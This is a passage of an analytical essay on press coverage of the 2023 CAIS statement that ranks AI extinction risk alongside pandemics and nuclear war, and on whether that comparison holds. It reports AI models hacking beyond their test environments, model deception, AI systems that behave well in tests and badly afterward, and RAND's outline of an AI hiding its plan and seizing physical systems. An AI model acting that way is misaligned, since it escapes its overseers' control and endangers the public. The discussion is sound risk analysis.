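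## How did the press report the comparison?

Many large news outlets adopted the equal-importance reading, telling readers that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. The signed statement made a weaker claim, but the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had encouraged the stronger one. Its press release was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which omitted pandemics before any newspaper did.

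Below the headline, CAIS wrote that concern about AI was "reminiscent of early discussions about atomic energy" and quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs: "We knew the world would not be the same". The quotation is an odd choice because Oppenheimer was recalling the first test explosion, when it was already too late for the conversations "before the creation of the atomic bomb" that Hendrycks asked for two sentences later. Hendrycks made the point better in an Associated Press report carried by PBS, where he compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who urged caution although nobody had yet built a bomb.

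CAIS had cited COVID-19 to make a point about timing, while Oppenheimer's words were about how grave the danger was. Headline writers focused on the gravity of the danger and mostly ignored the point about timing.

### From "alongside" to "on a par"

The statement lists reducing the risk from AI as a priority alongside reducing other risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. A government can give two dangers similar priority without thinking they are equally large. A health ministry, for example, might rank measles with cancer because vaccines are cheap, although cancer kills far more people. Many reporters, however, compared the dangers themselves. The Financial Times used the verb "rivals" in Criddle (2023), *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals 'pandemics and nuclear war'*, and TIME used "as risky as" in *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say*.

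Other editors shortened the list as well. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), a reprint of the Washington Post's report, leaves pandemics out of its headline, as does Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. The Daily Mail went furthest, putting "as bad as nuclear war" in quotation marks below the headline of Allen's *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’*, although the statement doesn't contain those words.

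The New York Times, the BBC and the AP focused their headlines on extinction and left out the comparison, as in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* and an early version of the AP story published by TribLive, *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). Headlines like these surprised Schneier.

| Outlet | Headline wording | Where the outlet makes the comparison | Reading it implies |
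|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times (Roose) | "Risk of Extinction" | First sentence: "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars" | Equal importance |
| Washington Post (in The Spokesman-Review) | "on par with nukes" | Headline | Equal importance |
| Financial Times (Criddle) | "rivals 'pandemics and nuclear war'" | Headline | Equal importance |
| TIME | "as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War" | Headline | Equal importance |
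| BBC | "could lead to extinction" | Well down the article: "compares the risk to that posed by nuclear war" | Unclear |
| AP (in TribLive) | "threatens extinction" | Only in the quoted statement | None of its own |
| Australia's ABC | "should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war" | Headline | Shared list |

Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* (2023), has the BBC's headline above a one-line summary in which the company heads call the threat "as great as pandemics and nuclear war". If the BBC wrote that line, people who saw only the summary got a stronger claim than people who read the article.

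A few British reports stayed closer to the statement's text. According to Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), the Guardian wrote that AI belonged "in the same class as" pandemics and nuclear wars, which treats the three as risks of the same kind. The PA news agency kept the statement's idea of priority but made the priority equal, writing in LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023) that the risks deserved "the same urgency as nuclear war".

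Reuters spread the equal-importance reading widely. Its report from Stockholm, which Malay Mail (2023) printed in Malaysia, said the signatories were urging policymakers to "equate at par" the risk from AI with those from pandemics and nuclear war, though they had not urged this. Thai PBS World ran the same sentence, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn used a close variant in *Dangers posed by AI on a par with ‘pandemics, nuclear war’*. In South Africa, Reuters copy appeared in BusinessLIVE's *AI threat on par with ‘pandemics and nuclear war’, industry executives warn* (2023). Because many of these outlets in Asia and Africa were reprinting one reporter's reading, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks of how journalists understood the statement. Reuters also told these readers that Musk and others had been "the first ones to cite potential risks to society in April", which gets the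 month of the pause letter wrong and overlooks more than twenty years of earlier warnings.

The press release probably made these mistakes more likely. Reuters had certainly seen it, because its report mentions that CAIS singled out Meta for not signing. But a hurried reader might also take "alongside" to mean "on a par", and an editor short of space would cut "pandemics" even without the release.

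The wording also changed to present pandemics and nuclear wars as threats to human survival, whereas CAIS had used the word "extinction" only for AI. In *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, Bove (2023) told Fortune's readers that AI posed threats to "humanity's survival on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made the same change when reporters asked him about the warning. According to the BBC, he said that reports of AI posing "existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars" would worry people.

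The astronomer Martin Rees, who had helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, kept the comparison with pandemics but rejected the warning of extinction. Nerlich quotes him in The Independent on 4 June as saying that AI posed "a pandemic-scale threat" but would not bring humanity to an end.

### Executives, and a danger without a mechanism

CAIS credited the warning to scientists and named Hinton and Bengio before any company head. Most headlines emphasized the companies instead. TIME used "Top CEOs", the Financial Times "AI executives" and the New York Times "Industry Leaders", while Business Insider listed three firms in Gendron (2023), *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war*. People who read only these headlines would not have known that the first list of signatories included roughly a hundred AI professors.

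Journalists had favored industry in earlier coverage of AI. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British reporting on AI in which 33 percent of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. In this case, though, emphasizing industry was also sound news judgment because, as TIME pointed out, the new statement differed from the pause letter in having the signatures of the most powerful people at the AI companies.

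Roose described the company heads as being in an "unusual position" because they were asking for tighter rules on something they were building. The technology site Futurism opened with "Massive cognitive dissonance incoming" and joked that Altman was probably doing more than anyone alive to bring about advanced AI. The Washington Post repeated Altman's answer to Congress that it was better to release the technology while it was still weak enough for society to study.

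Reporters had trouble explaining how AI would kill everyone, because CAIS hadn't explained it in the statement. DW headed its account of the text "Details scant". Roose observed that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen".

The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction, so the BBC listed four scenarios from CAIS's website. People might use AI to make chemical weapons, misinformation might destabilize society, a few regimes might use AI for surveillance and censorship, or humans might come to depend on machines as they do in the film *Wall-E*. Although the article was about extinction, humanity would survive most of these disasters, including surveillance and dependence on machines.

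The Post described a scenario in which AI "grows sentient and attempts to destroy humans in some way". Krueger told the AP on the same day that an AI didn't need to be self-aware to threaten humanity. He said some scientists had hesitated to speak up because they didn't want to seem to be predicting "consciousness or AI doing something magic". A report by NPR, the American public radio network, published by WHYY as *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, opens by saying it is "time to impose limits" so that AI models don't take control, though CAIS had not asked for limits.

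The statement did not describe how AI could cause extinction, so nuclear war was the most concrete thing in it. That may better explain why so many headlines mentioned nuclear war than any decision editors made about what "alongside" meant.

Few of the reports examined the comparison. The BBC quoted LeCun, Narayanan and the Oxford researcher Elizabeth Renieris against the warning, but none of their remarks dealt with pandemics or nuclear war. The Post quoted Tim Wu, a former White House technology adviser, who said that the harms of AI were not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". But the Post had interviewed Wu the week before, so he can't have been responding to the published statement. He may have had in mind Altman's proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

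### The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin* in 1945, so it was unusually well placed to judge the comparison with nuclear war. But its short, skeptical report, published on the day of the release, didn't discuss the comparison. Goudarzi (2023) quoted the statement and asked why companies would keep improving a technology that frightened them. She wrote that AI "isn't a natural disaster, like a tsunami", and that if it was causing existential worry, perhaps it was time to "put the brakes on". The only expert she quoted in response was the linguist Emily Bender, who called the warning a distraction.

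The tsunami remark is relevant to the comparison, though Goudarzi didn't apply it. People choose to build nuclear weapons, as they do AI, whereas a natural pandemic is much closer to a tsunami. By her reasoning, AI belongs with nuclear weapons and not with natural pandemics.

A week later the Columbia Journalism Review asked John Mecklin, the *Bulletin*'s editor, whether AI developers who raised the alarm were so different from the bomb makers who had started his magazine. He replied that the *Bulletin* had always published conflicting views, and gave as an example a Newsweek article from the previous month, co-written by the *Bulletin*'s chief executive and headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". She had therefore made a bolder comparison than CAIS's shortly before the *Bulletin*'s reporter passed over the subject. Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led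 governments to take the dangers seriously and start designing rules.

The interviewer's parallel is imperfect because the *Bulletin*'s founders spoke up after the United States had built and used the bomb, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were warning about systems they still meant to build.

### What content analyses found

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Software labelled the kind of situation described in each of 49,120 sentences about AI. For example, in "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", it identifies a warning, a speaker (the artists) and a topic. Linguists call such a situation a semantic frame, a narrower idea than the frames of Benford and Snow.

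Media attention to AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT appeared. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage, and writers linked AI more often with danger. But the sample of coverage behind these findings ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release, so nearly all of this change came before the statement, and CAIS was addressing journalists who were already alarmed. The sample also leaves out subscription sites, including those of the New York Times and the Washington Post.

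Extinction was a minor theme in news coverage of AI over a longer period. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They had an AI model summarize every harm that each article mentioned, which gave them 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Societal risks ranked first of six categories. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of environmental ones, with about 9 percent in Europe and 7 percent in North America. These totals cover almost three years, so there could still have been a burst of extinction stories in the early summer of 2023. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers from retrieving about three quarters of the articles they wanted.

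Nerlich made a more informal survey. On 8 June 2023 she searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Comparisons with bombs recurred in the British articles years before the statement, including Musk's remark about "nukes" and Bostrom's image of children playing with a bomb. This suggests that newspaper readers had seen the nuclear half of the comparison before. Her search would have missed articles that used "extinction" but not "existential risk".

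Studies that include newspapers in other languages suggest that alarm wasn't the only response. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability", but also more criticism and uncertainty than earlier accounts of media hype had implied. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* describes the change after ChatGPT in its subtitle as "From concern to optimism", nearly the opposite of what Ryazanov and colleagues found in English-language coverage. None of these studies seems to have counted how often journalists compared AI with pandemics or nuclear war.

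### The Coxon resignation in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

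This time, reporters covering Coxon's resignation rarely compared AI risk to pandemics or nuclear war. Fortune's report, Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, took its headline from Coxon's metaphor, as Stanciuc had. The AP report, published by PBS as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), opened with AI's "potential to elude human control". The Turkish outlet Harici did make a comparison, but to *The Terminator*, in which machines are at war with humanity in 2029.

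Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why more than 100 million people had viewed Coxon's post when a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. He compared Coxon with others who had quit AI companies and with more than 1,100 employees who had signed a letter in July 2026. He didn't mention the 2023 statement, although the heads of three leading AI companies had signed it. The article's only nuclear comparison came from polls that found Americans more opposed to a local data center than to a nuclear power plant. Lichtenberg thought anger about data centers had prepared people to believe the worst about AI.

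By that account, readers in 2026 no longer needed a comparison with a familiar disaster to take the danger seriously. A simpler explanation is that reporters repeat whatever comparison their source uses. The sentence they had to quote in 2023 mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, and in 2026 their source wrote about gambling.

Later commentary still compared AI risk to nuclear war, but more hopefully. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, suggested that the problem might be "more fixable than the Cold War ever was". Fortune's AI reporter, Forlini (2026), was less encouraged, complaining in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" DW had noted in 2023 that the statement also left this question unanswered.

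## Is AI risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with a record of accurate predictions thought AI was more likely than disease or nuclear war to wipe out humanity, but that nuclear war was the most likely of the three to kill a tenth of it. Few of the statement's critics have disputed such figures. They have objected that AI has never caused a disaster of this kind, that the danger is too distant to be urgent, or that AI is too unlike a virus or a warhead for the comparison to hold.

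### A danger without a precedent

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population in 1918, and that diseases European colonists carried to the Americas may have killed 90 percent of the people living there. Nuclear weapons destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945. AI has caused no disaster comparable to any of these. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which helped shape American nuclear strategy, wrote in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that pandemics and nuclear war were "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

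Andrew Ng could see how AI might cause bias or job losses, but not how it could lead to extinction. In *Existential Risk?*, he also relayed the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a moral panic. The examples, taken from a website that collects such panics, include fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

A list of false alarms leaves out warnings that proved correct, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's concern about atomic bombs years before anyone built one. Ng considered the question open, though, and promised to talk to people who could explain the danger to him.

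According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", although he also thinks any estimate is a wild guess. A person can rank two dangers without putting a number on either, but the ranking depends on the same guesswork.

Unlike AI, pandemics and nuclear war have precedents for catastrophes short of extinction, but none of the three has a precedent for extinction itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly. Past epidemics are good evidence that disease can kill hundreds of millions of people, but they are also evidence that humanity survives such epidemics.

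Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that we can't wait for a precedent when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Requiring a precedent would mean rejecting every warning of extinction, even a correct one.

Biologists have already acted on a danger with no precedent. In 2024 a group of leading researchers called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody had made such an organism, but the group thought it would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

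Still, a warning needs some evidence. When some people feared that particle colliders would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, physicists could answer that cosmic rays collide at much higher energies all the time without doing so. AI offers no such natural experiment, so researchers have to study how existing systems behave. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that an OpenAI model hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it in an isolated environment. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their own systems had also carried out hacks. These incidents are much stronger evidence that AI can act outside the limits its developers set than that it could kill everyone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

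Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the May 2023 rebuttal, returned to the problem of evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), written with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm because its goals differ from what its developers intended, as a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. An analyst who gives nuclear war a 10 percent chance in the next decade can't do the same, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't count nuclear war as speculative.

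The distinction weakens the comparison less than it seems to. Governments had good reason to plan for an impact by the asteroid YR4 when the best estimate of its probability was 2 percent. Human extinction from nuclear war is speculative in this sense, even though nuclear war itself isn't. It depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere and how badly crops would fail, and scientists disagree about both. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one study in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, and another that predicts less soot and milder effects. Further research could show that the risk of extinction from nuclear war is zero.

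Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risk from misaligned AI might be zero. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. The argument fails if a system can behave well during tests and badly afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider this an engineering problem that AI can help solve. A reader who expects AI deception to improve faster than people's ability to detect it will think the risk is well above zero.

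### A danger that was "a way off yet"

Lazar and colleagues thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet", and contrasted it with COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Their standard of urgency doesn't suit pandemics well. The World Health Organization had ended its COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023. Between outbreaks, no pandemic is urgent in their sense, but that is when governments have to build laboratories and fill stockpiles. Arms control also takes a long time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If AI needs a similar treaty, governments have to start work on it long before the danger arrives.

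They also argued that people can collectively control the future of AI, perhaps more than they can control pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like AI". This argument weakens their own demand for urgency, because if people can prevent the danger by deciding not to build something, the best time to decide is before anyone has built it.

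The danger also looks much closer than it did in May 2023. By December 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they did a growing share of the leading companies' research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down considerably. Lazar and colleagues had expected runaway AI to need an unforeseeable scientific advance, but many researchers now expect it to come from AI systems that improve themselves.

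People inside AI companies have become more specific about the danger. When Hubinger backed Coxon's warning in September 2026, he put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", according to Maxwell, though he considered the risk from existing models low. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said days earlier that AI was entering an uncontrollable phase. In its August safety report, Anthropic described "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research and said it was less confident than before that the risk from such research was low.

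These are opinions from people who work on the problem they describe. But opinions are relevant here, because the objection was a guess that most signatories thought the danger was distant. That guess was plausible in 2023. By late 2026, at least some of the best-informed people in the field thought a catastrophe could come within ten years.

Narayanan hasn't accepted this timetable. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, he says AI will transform society "Over decades" and that "we're on track" with catastrophic risks, though there is still work to do. He and Kapoor base this "normal technology" view on how slowly organizations adopt inventions. A company that buys a powerful model still has to build products around it, change how its employees work and satisfy regulators.

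*AI as Normal Technology* also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have disproved these predictions or soon will. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the reply. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, although in a separate comparison the ten best bots only tied with a team of ten professional forecasters. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. The original prediction may still hold, since neither the forecasting nor the persuasion results directly compare AI with people using AI.

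Slow adoption of AI is a better reason to expect employment to change gradually than to expect safety. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They expect rivals to match the most advanced models within months, and they call preparing society for AI misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, "the urgent priority". One of them had earlier joined two other people in telling the statement's signatories that the related but separate danger of extinction wasn't urgent.

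Lazar and colleagues challenged the company heads to shut down their data centers if they thought the danger was close. That challenge is harder to answer in 2026 than it was in 2023. Coxon said that Anthropic kept going because it feared others would build superintelligence less responsibly.

### What the estimates say

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were experts in subjects such as AI, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar, writing with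 the institute, compares their median forecasts with Ord's figures.

| Danger | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (AI experts) | A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 (superforecasters) | A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | – | 0.8% | – |
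| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – | 1% | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | – | 4% | – |

The AI experts' median estimates cover only AI. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Ord's category, existential catastrophe, is broader than extinction. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that a detailed discussion would spread dangerous information.

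Ord and the superforecasters both thought AI was the most likely of these dangers to end humanity, but they disagreed about the size of the gap. The superforecasters' figure for AI is about five times their figure for nuclear war, while Ord's is a hundred times his. Hadshar incorrectly writes that both considered AI about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to end humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics too high. A lower estimate would widen the gap between AI and pandemics.

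The ranking is different for disasters short of extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and pathogens slightly less likely than AI. The three risks are fairly close on this measure, which fits the statement's phrase "societal-scale risks".

A rough calculation of expected deaths combines the two measures. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' figures imply at least 44 million expected deaths from AI, 37 million from nuclear war and 15 million from pathogens. This assumes that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the smallest number that qualifies, so the true totals would be higher. It also treats the group's median answers as if they were one person's beliefs. Even so, the totals for AI and nuclear war are close enough to make the equal-importance reading seem reasonable.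 The AI experts' figures imply at least 312 million expected deaths from AI, about seven times the superforecasters' total.

It is hard to know which group to trust. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088 percent. Predicting other people's answers well might be a sign of good judgment, but superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with each other. They predicted other superforecasters' answers better than the experts did, but were no better at predicting the experts' answers.

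The forecasts also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute asked participants in a later survey to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The higher figures are a better starting point for anyone who now expects such AI well before 2070. But the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', so the disagreement wasn't only about when advanced AI would arrive. Some participants doubted that an AI would make the effort to kill millions of people in remote places. Others replied that it might have many ways to do so and would need to succeed only once.

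The institute also asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, and both gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers. They may have thought that AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was further from getting its fair share. A government could therefore accept their low estimates and still spend its next dollar on AI.

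Newer figures for AI are mostly higher, but people define the outcome differently. In a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something equally bad. Axios lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, about 20 percent from Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Amodei for a "catastrophic outcome" and 99.99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". The Axios list doesn't include their figures for nuclear war or pandemics, so readers can't use it to check the comparison.

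### RAND's attempt to find a way

Vermeer doubted that such predictions were much use to policymakers, so he proposed a different kind of study, which he carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether it would try. RAND published the results in 2025.

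According to Scientific American, even an AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout wouldn't cover all the usable farmland.

Pathogens were more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The pathogens would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

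Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the plastic people make every year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to have the gases made and released without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

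According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found that AI was unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. The team concluded that an AI would need to do four things to kill everyone: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI capable of all four, perhaps by accident. He opposed halting AI development because people care about its benefits, but he considered safety research worthwhile even for those who doubt that extinction is possible.

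Vermeer presented the study as skeptical, but it casts more doubt on extinction from nuclear war than on extinction from AI. If an AI that wanted to kill everyone could not do it with every warhead in the world, governments fighting an ordinary war could not either. The AI could also use pathogens or industrial gases. RAND's analysis therefore implies that extinction is more plausible from AI than from nuclear war.

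The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that considering three methods was not enough, since a system much more intelligent than people might find others. It also argued that an AI could take control without first killing many people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could wipe out humanity later by any method, however slow.

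The example exaggerates how easy this would be. The Dutch had already been fighting a losing war on the ground for four days, and they surrendered to people who needed them alive. But RAND left out the possibility that an AI could take power before killing everyone, which is the scenario that worries many researchers most. A commenter objected that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is a fair defense of the study's calculations, but it doesn't justify concluding that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, because killing everyone would be easier once people had lost the power to resist.

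### Warheads and software

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some cover the years when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Others cover deterrence between rival powers, international bodies and treaties, or safety rules for reactors.

Critics of the nuclear analogy have found many differences. A nuclear weapon is a single kind of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. Private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear research from early on. Software is hard to detect and changes quickly. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has united them as Hiroshima did.

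Several of the works Hatz reviews discuss what inspectors could count in AI, as they count enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the best candidate, because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to find than uranium. Once someone has published a trained model, others can also copy it without the chips its developers needed. Nuclear weapons can't be copied this way, because building one from stolen plans still requires uranium or plutonium.

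Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences, and sometimes because of them. For example, Hendrycks and his co-authors later adapted the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction, proposing that rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Other writers take a warning from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, so a plan for AI that locks in one country's advantage may fail for the same reason. Hatz also thinks that such precedents make ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss, since great powers seriously considered giving up control of nuclear technology in the 1940s, even though they didn't do it.

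Her argument is persuasive about research, but it gives less support to the statement's comparison. She included only works that used nuclear history to learn about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, so nearly everyone she read had already decided that the analogy was worth pursuing. A historian can also learn from differences between almost any two technologies, but that doesn't make them the same kind of danger, which the same-kind reading requires.

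Narayanan and Kapoor would compare most AI accidents with accidents at nuclear power stations. They set aside military AI, which they agree is a concern. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced to build unsafe power stations, because an accident does most of its harm in the country where it happens. They expect the harm from AI accidents to be similarly local, which gives each country its own reasons to be careful. This argument applies much better to a faulty medical AI than to an AI that copies itself across borders.

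Responding to the statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack's *Today's AI Threat* (2024) called it misleading to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. They suggested comparing it to nuclear winter instead, whose effects would spread through the world's systems in complex and uncertain ways, and pointed to the ways AI already spreads disinformation and weakens democracy. But CAIS's phrase "nuclear war" covers nuclear winter as well as the attack itself, and in some models the famine that follows kills more people than the bombs do. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack reject the idea that an AI disaster must be sudden, but that idea isn't in the statement.

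### How AI resembles a pandemic

Nobody seems to have published a review of the pandemic analogy as thorough as Hatz's, although pandemics come first in the statement. The pandemic analogy is in some ways the better one. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, whereas AI models spread cheaply once released. He thinks traditional treaties may be too slow to deal with this. A virus spreads in a similar way, and a government that has contained every known case can still face another outbreak the next month.

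AI risk most closely resembles the risk from engineered pathogens. Biology, like AI, has many uses, and research that produces a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that progress in biology is reducing the money, expertise and equipment that a dangerous project needs, so a small group might one day be able to cause a global disaster. Building a nuclear arsenal would be much harder for a small group.

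Some pandemic scenarios resemble worries about deceptive AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" pandemic, in which a pathogen with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill. An AI that behaved well until people depended on it would be dangerous for the same reason, because they would discover the problem only after it had spread everywhere.

But a pathogen can only evolve, not plan, so it can't look for another way into a village that has closed its road. In RAND's analysis, isolated communities were the main obstacle to extinction by disease, and an intelligent opponent might overcome it. People also have no reason to want a pandemic, whereas millions pay for AI and use it every day, so governments that restricted it would have to justify the loss to them.

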